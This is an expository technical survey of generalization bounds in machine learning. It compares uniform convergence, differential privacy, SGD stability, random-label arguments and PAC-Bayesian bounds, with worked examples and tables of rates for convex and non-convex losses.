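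Two papers from 2023 proved limits on information-theoretic bounds for stochastic convex optimisation. Livni showed that an algorithm with low excess population loss may need mutual information that grows with the dimension. Haghifam and colleagues showed that neither these bounds nor PAC-Bayesian ones can give the optimal rate for gradient descent, even with Gaussian noise added to the last iterate. In 2026, Burla and Livni still listed information-theoretic bounds among the explanations that fall short in this setting.

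### Privacy as the only argument

Differential privacy bounds the gap without any coupling, since γ ≤ B(ε/2 + δ). To make this small, one has to lower ε, and the training loss then suffers. With B = 2LR and negligible δ, the bound on γ is LRε. The best private algorithms have an excess training loss of order LR√d/(εn), ignoring logarithms. The two are equal when ε = d^(1/4)/√n, and the excess population loss is then of order

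LR·d^(1/4)/√n.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta obtained this rate in 2014. For n = d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 2019 analysis of noisy SGD used coupling to prove stability, which removed the factor d^(1/4) from the non-private part of the guarantee.

### The dispute over trained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence cannot explain why some trained models generalize, even when it is applied only to the models that the training algorithm produces. A linear classifier is one example.

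Let each input consist of one informative feature ya, where y is the label, and a D-dimensional noise vector ξ that is independent of y, with random direction and squared length 2na². One gradient step from zero on the logistic loss gives a multiple of w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. On a fresh example, the informative feature contributes na² to y⟨w, x⟩, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 2na²√(n/D), which is 0.2na² when D = 100n. The classifier w is therefore wrong on about three in ten million fresh examples.

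Reversing the noise vector of every training example, while keeping the labels and the informative features, gives a mirrored training set. On each mirrored example, the noise memorized by the classifier contributes −2na², so y⟨w, x⟩ is about −na². With 10,000 training examples, the classifier almost certainly misclassifies every mirrored one. The mirrored set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. So for almost every training set, running the algorithm on its mirror image would produce a model with practically no population error but 100% error on the original set. Any collection of models that contains the algorithm's usual outputs includes such models, so uniform convergence over it gives a bound near 1.

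This is consistent with the dimension-free bound for linear models, which applies to Lipschitz losses and not to the number of mistakes. If we scale the inputs and w to length 1, the classifier separates the labels by a margin of only about 0.4/√n, so a change of order 1/√n in the hinge loss is enough to make every correct answer wrong.

The error on the mirrored set is far above the population error, so the failure is again in the harmless direction, and a bound on F − F_S alone would avoid it. But to prove that bound for these models, we would first have to know that they all have low population error, which is what we wanted to show.

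Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 by applying uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained model and bounding the difference between the two separately. In the example, we can make a stand-in by deleting the noise coordinates from w. It classifies by the sign of the informative feature, makes no errors, and disagrees with the trained classifier on only about three in ten million fresh examples. Apart from its scale, the stand-in is the same for every training set, so we don't need a bound over many models. Finding such a stand-in for a real network is difficult because we don't know which features are noise.

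Papers differ on how much the 2019 result proves. Leroux and colleagues describe it as proof that every uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning. Koren and colleagues describe it as a setting where uniform convergence fails to explain SGD even though the gap is small, which is closer to what an example like this can establish. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider it still unclear whether uniform convergence explains practical networks and list results on both sides.

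Some recent bounds cover only the models that training visits on the given dataset. This set depends on the data, so the bounds contain an extra term for that dependence, and the term is usually impossible to compute for practical optimisers. The survey by Leroux and colleagues describes work from 2026 that replaces the term with a stability assumption on the whole training path.

### The guarantees side by side

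The table gives each guarantee on excess population loss for L = R = 1, omitting constants and logarithms. The ERM rows assume that training reaches the minimum training loss, however many passes that takes. The guarantees from the stability of SGD are for training without privacy noise. The guarantee for a single pass is at least as good as every other in the table, and its proof is the shortest. Stability is still useful for private training, where the algorithm of Bassily and colleagues reuses its data, and for any run of several passes whose training loss we can measure.

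| Argument | Conditions on the loss | Rate | Passes over the data | Value at n = d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence, any ERM | Lipschitz | √(d/n) | any number | 1 |
| Uniform convergence, any ERM of a linear model | Lipschitz in ⟨w, x⟩ | 1/√n | any number | 0.01 |
| Bregman divergence, any ERM | convex, Lipschitz | d/n + 1/√n | any number | 1 |
| Stability of the penalised ERM | convex, Lipschitz | 1/√n | order n | 0.01 |
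| Fresh examples, single-pass SGD | convex, Lipschitz | 1/√n | 1 | 0.01 |
| Stability of SGD | convex, Lipschitz, smooth | 1/√n | 1 | 0.01 |
| Stability of SGD | convex, Lipschitz | 1/√n | order n | 0.01 |
| Privacy alone, full-batch noisy descent | convex, Lipschitz | d^(1/4)/√n | n/√d | 0.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, Gaussian noise added to an ERM | Lipschitz | (d/n)^(1/4) | any number | 1 |

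## Non-convex losses and neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so guarantees that rely on convexity do not apply. For smooth non-convex losses, coupling still bounds γ, but over long runs the bound is useful only if the step size shrinks about as fast as 1/t. If a training procedure can fit random labels, its γ is too large to explain why the procedure works on real labels, and no better proof can change that.

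### Steps that stretch distances

On a smooth convex function, a gradient step with η ≤ 2/β never pushes two parameter vectors apart. On a hilltop it does. For f(w) = −βw²/2, the step sends w to (1 + ηβ)w and so multiplies the distance between any two points by 1 + ηβ. Smoothness rules out anything worse, because the two gradients differ by at most β times the distance. Shared noise still cancels, projection still cannot increase the distance, and the replaced example contributes as much as before. The recurrence becomes

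E[Δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + ηβ)E[Δₜ] + 2ηL/n.

With a constant step size, this gives

γ ≤ (2L²/(βn)) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − 1).

For n = 10,000, L = β = 1 and η = 0.01, the non-convex bound exceeds 1 after 856 steps, which is less than a tenth of one pass through the data if each step uses one example. The convex bound for the same run is 0.0017.

The exponential growth can happen. Zhang and colleagues, in the same work that gave the first lower bounds for smooth convex losses, prove that for non-convex losses with constant steps, γ can be at least e^(aT/2)/n², where a is proportional to the step size. Their construction uses an unbounded quadratic with a direction of negative curvature. If the loss has range B, γ cannot grow beyond B.

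### Step sizes that shrink as 1/t

Hardt and colleagues avoid the exponential by using steps of size c/t. If the two runs separate at step t, later steps multiply the separation by at most

(1 + βc/(t+1)) · … · (1 + βc/T) ≤ (T/t)^q, with q = βc,

because the sum of 1/k from t + 1 to T is at most log(T/t). Early separations grow the most, but the algorithm probably does not meet the replaced example early. With one random example per step, the proof is as follows.

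1. Choose a step t₀. The algorithm draws the replaced example in its first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. In that case the loss changes by at most B.
2. Otherwise the two runs are still identical after t₀ steps. Each later step t adds at most 2cL/(tn) to the expected distance, and the steps after it stretch this by at most (T/t)^q. Summing over t bounds the final expected distance by (2L/(βn))(T/t₀)^q.
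3. Together, the two cases give γ ≤ Bt₀/n + (2L²/(βn))(T/t₀)^q.
4. The best t₀ is (2cL²/B)^(1/(1+q)) · T^(q/(1+q)), and then

γ ≤ (1 + 1/q) · (B/n) · (2cL²/B)^(1/(1+q)) · T^(q/(1+q)).

Hardt and colleagues get n − 1 instead of n because they set up the recurrence slightly differently. Without the first step of the argument, the exponent of T would be q instead of q/(1+q).

With B = L = β = c = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 2.8√T/n, or 0.09 after ten passes. However, such a run trains very little, because its 100,000 step sizes add up to about 12, the same total as 1,200 steps of size 0.01.

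The bound is also much worse for a less smooth loss. If β is 100, then q is 100, the power of T is 0.99, and the bound exceeds 1 after about 1.1 passes over the data. This is hardly better than the bound BT/n, which holds for any algorithm that draws one random example per step, because the algorithm may never draw the replaced one. Weight decay helps a little, since a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² lowers the stretching factor to 1 + η(β − λ). Full-batch descent uses the replaced example from the first step, so it doesn't benefit from the argument that this example may first be drawn late in training. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for full-batch descent.

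### Whether the power of T is right

For small q and T > n, Zhang and colleagues prove that γ can be of order T^q/n^(1+q), up to 1% in the exponent. They also state an upper bound of 2L²T^q/n^(1+q) for SGD that goes through the data in random order, and one with an extra factor of 8 log n for random draws. A simple example contradicts these upper bounds, which would otherwise improve on the bound of Hardt and colleagues whenever T^(q/(1+q)) is below n.

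Suppose ordinary examples have the loss cos w and a special example has the loss −sin w. Both losses are 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth. We set c = 1, so q = 1, and both runs start at w = 0, a maximum of cos w. The run on a dataset of only ordinary examples never moves. If one example is special, the run stays at 0 until it samples that example at some step t, and then moves to 1/t. Later steps multiply its distance from 0 by about T/t, until it approaches the minimum of cos w at π. It gets most of the way to π if t is below about √T, which happens with probability about √T/n.

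Averaged over t, the loss on an ordinary example changes by about 1.6√T/n. The bound of Hardt and colleagues is 4√T/n here, so it scales correctly with T and n. For n = 10,000 and T = 20,000, the change is 0.022, which exceeds the stated upper bound of 0.0004 for random order. The version for random draws fails in the same way for larger n. The proof appears to take a bound for runs that have not yet used the replaced example and apply it to runs that use that example at the next step.

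The same example shows that the power q/(1+q) is correct for other fixed values of q. But the example depends on starting exactly at the top. A random starting point, or noise in the first few steps, would send both runs down the same side. So, like the construction for non-smooth losses, the example does not show that noisy SGD is this unstable.

### Early measurements of parameter distance

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues also measured how fast two training runs separate in practice. They used image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank. They trained each network twice with the same random seed, on datasets that differed in one randomly chosen example.

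The distance between the parameters grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap, and the gap and the distance tended to rise together. The parameters of the ImageNet model separated considerably faster when the replaced example came at the start of each pass than when it came at the end, which is consistent with the role in the proof of when the example is first used.

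These runs suggest that the exponential bound is pessimistic for typical data, but they say little about the worst case, which γ measures.

### The random-label argument

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label from the ten classes. A small Inception network with 1.6 million parameters still fitted all the training labels, with no change to the learning rate. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the whole training set and reached 86% test accuracy. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

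This rules out uniform stability as an explanation for the network's success. The argument is simplest with two classes and the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose a training procedure fits any labels perfectly, as long as no input occurs twice. Its training error is then always 0.
2. Draw inputs from the real distribution and label each by a coin toss. The label of a fresh example is independent of the trained model, so the population error is ½.
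3. The expected generalization gap on this data is ½. Since γ is at least as large as the expected gap, γ ≥ ½.
4. The definition of γ covers every dataset, so γ is the same number when the labels are real. There the guarantee is that the population error is at most 0 + γ, which is no better than guessing.

With ten classes the same argument gives γ ≥ 0.9, and the measured gap was 0.90.

A direct comparison gives an even larger γ. If the procedure fits a dataset both before and after we flip one image's label, its prediction on that image changes from right to wrong under the original label, so γ = 1. A network that can memorize one wrong label in an otherwise correct dataset is therefore as unstable as possible in the 0–1 loss.

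Changing the loss does not avoid the problem. On a random binary label, every model has an expected logistic loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. If a network reaches a training loss of 0.05 on such labels, its γ for the logistic loss is at least 0.64.

The argument applies to the whole procedure, including the stopping rule. A run too short to fit random labels can still have a small γ. In the experiments, however, fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones.

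### Stability that depends on the data

The random-label argument does not rule out on-average stability, which is defined for a single distribution, because random labels come from a different one. Hardt and Recht suggest that a weaker, data-dependent notion of this kind might still explain deep networks. But on-average stability is equivalent to a small expected gap, so one still needs a way to bound it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues remark that it has been hard to use effectively.

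Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, keep the argument of Hardt and colleagues but replace the worst-case smoothness β with a quantity that depends on the distribution and the starting point. This quantity is roughly the average curvature at the start, plus a term that grows with the gap between the starting loss and the best possible population loss. If a network starts near a good solution, for example after training on a related task, the stability bound can grow with a much smaller power of T.

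For a network trained from scratch, this bound does little to separate real labels from random ones, because an untrained network has about the same loss on both. The best possible loss is lower for real labels, so the second term is larger for them. The bound also requires tiny step sizes. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, c can be at most 1/(8β² log T²), which is below 0.006 for β = 1 and T = 100,000. The step sizes then sum to less than 0.07 over the whole run. Zhang and colleagues left open whether any lower bound matches the data-dependent upper bounds.

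### Homogeneous networks

Steps of size c/t are rare in practice because they train slowly. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, allow steps of order 1/√t for some homogeneous networks. A network Φ is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number a multiplies its output by a^H. A network with three ReLU layers and no bias terms has H = 3, and adding normalised layers below them does not change H.

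The predicted class then depends only on the direction w/‖w‖, and a step of size η moves this direction as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would on the unit sphere. Ma and colleagues use the loss max{0, −yΦ(w; x)}, which shrinks the parameters during training. For H = 3, the step on the sphere is η‖w‖, which can be of order 1/t while η is of order 1/√t, because ‖w‖ is falling. The proof then applies the argument of Hardt and colleagues on the sphere. The theorem therefore permits a larger η, but the steps on the sphere are still of order 1/t, as in Hardt and colleagues' result.

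The theorem assumes noisy labels, so even the best model on the sphere has a positive population loss. It also assumes that the training loss never falls below half of this best population loss, which excludes networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. Some such condition is unavoidable because, if the training loss did fall that low, the gap would be at least half of the best population loss, for the same reason as with random labels.

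The bound on the expected gap is of order T^(m/(m+1))/n, where m is at least 4 and grows with the smoothness constant. In an example from the paper, with losses between 1 and 2.8, m is at least 34. For n = 10,000, the bound is then at least 0.92 after one pass and exceeds the range of the loss after about two passes. The theorem allows the number of passes to grow with n, but only as n^0.03 in this example. In the paper's experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, steps of order 1/√t gave faster training and better test accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

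### Stability of the whole training path

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, bound the largest generalization gap among all the models that a training run visits. They define a stability constant, written κ here, by comparing the paths from two training sets that differ in J examples. For any rule that picks a model from the first path, the second path must contain a model whose expected loss at every test point is within κJ of the picked model's.

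To bound the gap, they replace J training examples with fresh ones, at a cost of order κJ. The path no longer depends on the J original examples, so a Rademacher bound of order √(C/J) applies, where C measures the complexity of the path. Choosing J = κ^(−2/3) makes both terms of order κ^(1/3). One measure of complexity is the total length E of the shortest tree that connects all the visited models. In the form that Leroux and colleagues give in their survey, the expected largest gap for B = 1 is at most

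κ^(1/3) · (4 + 2√(2 log(1 + 4L√n · E))),

with an average over runs in the second term. Part of this bound comes from the actual path, so it can be larger for random labels than for real ones. The stability constant replaces the mutual-information term of earlier bounds.

The guarantee is weak because of κ. Tuci and colleagues estimate κ numerically and find that it falls as n grows, but the upper bound they can prove is much larger, at L times the sum of the argument stability of all the iterates. With that bound, the guarantee for non-convex projected SGD exceeds 1 after about 15 steps when the step sizes are c/t, L = R = β = 1, c is close to 1 and n = 10,000. If κ were as small as 1/n, the guarantee would be about 0.51 for a tree of length 1.

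### Which bounds are below 1 for real networks

If a training procedure can fit every set of labels, its uniform stability bound in the 0–1 loss cannot be below 1. Private training cannot fit every set, and its bound is below 1 for a network of any size. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the expected population error is at most 0.46 above the expected training error, by the inequality from the section on noise. It follows that a network trained privately with these values gets at least 4% of random binary training labels wrong on average.

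PAC-Bayesian methods give smaller proved bounds. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained distributions over networks to make such a bound small. On MNIST with all ten digits, their best bounds with a prior chosen without data were 0.32 for a fully connected network, which had a test error of 0.09, and 0.22 for a convolutional one, which had a test error of 0.05.

Maurer and colleagues report smaller values for ordinary Langevin training, but these are not proved guarantees. Their bound depends on the area under the curve of training loss against inverse temperature (see the section on noise), which is smaller for real labels than for random ones. On 8,000 MNIST images split into two groups of digits, the training error with real labels fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at an inverse temperature of 500. With random labels it reached about 0.1, but only at much lower temperatures, and the bound stayed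 above 0.5.

The results for real labels were:

| Task | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two groups of digits | fully connected | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| MNIST, two groups of digits | LeNet-5 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | fully connected | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | VGG-16 | 0.090 | 0.203 |
| MNIST, ten digits | fully connected | 0.034 | 0.247 |
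| MNIST, ten digits | convolutional | 0.018 | 0.203 |

The first four rows use 8,000 training examples and the last two the full training set.

These numbers are calibrated because the practical algorithm only approximates the Gibbs distribution. For the two-class tasks, Maurer and colleagues find the smallest factor that keeps the random-label bound at or above the true error of ½. They then multiply the real-label area by the same factor, assuming that the approximation distorts both areas equally. The bound is correct on random labels by construction, so only the real-label results test it.

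The calibration multiplied the area by 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10 for the fully connected networks in the table's two-class rows, and by 0.08 for LeNet-5. The experiments used step sizes of 0.005 to 0.01, but a rigorous calculation would need step sizes of order 10⁻⁷ even for the smallest network, which has 392,500 parameters. The calibrated bound was above the test error in every case that Maurer and colleagues tried, but they have proved the calibration assumption only for a simplified linear model at low temperature.
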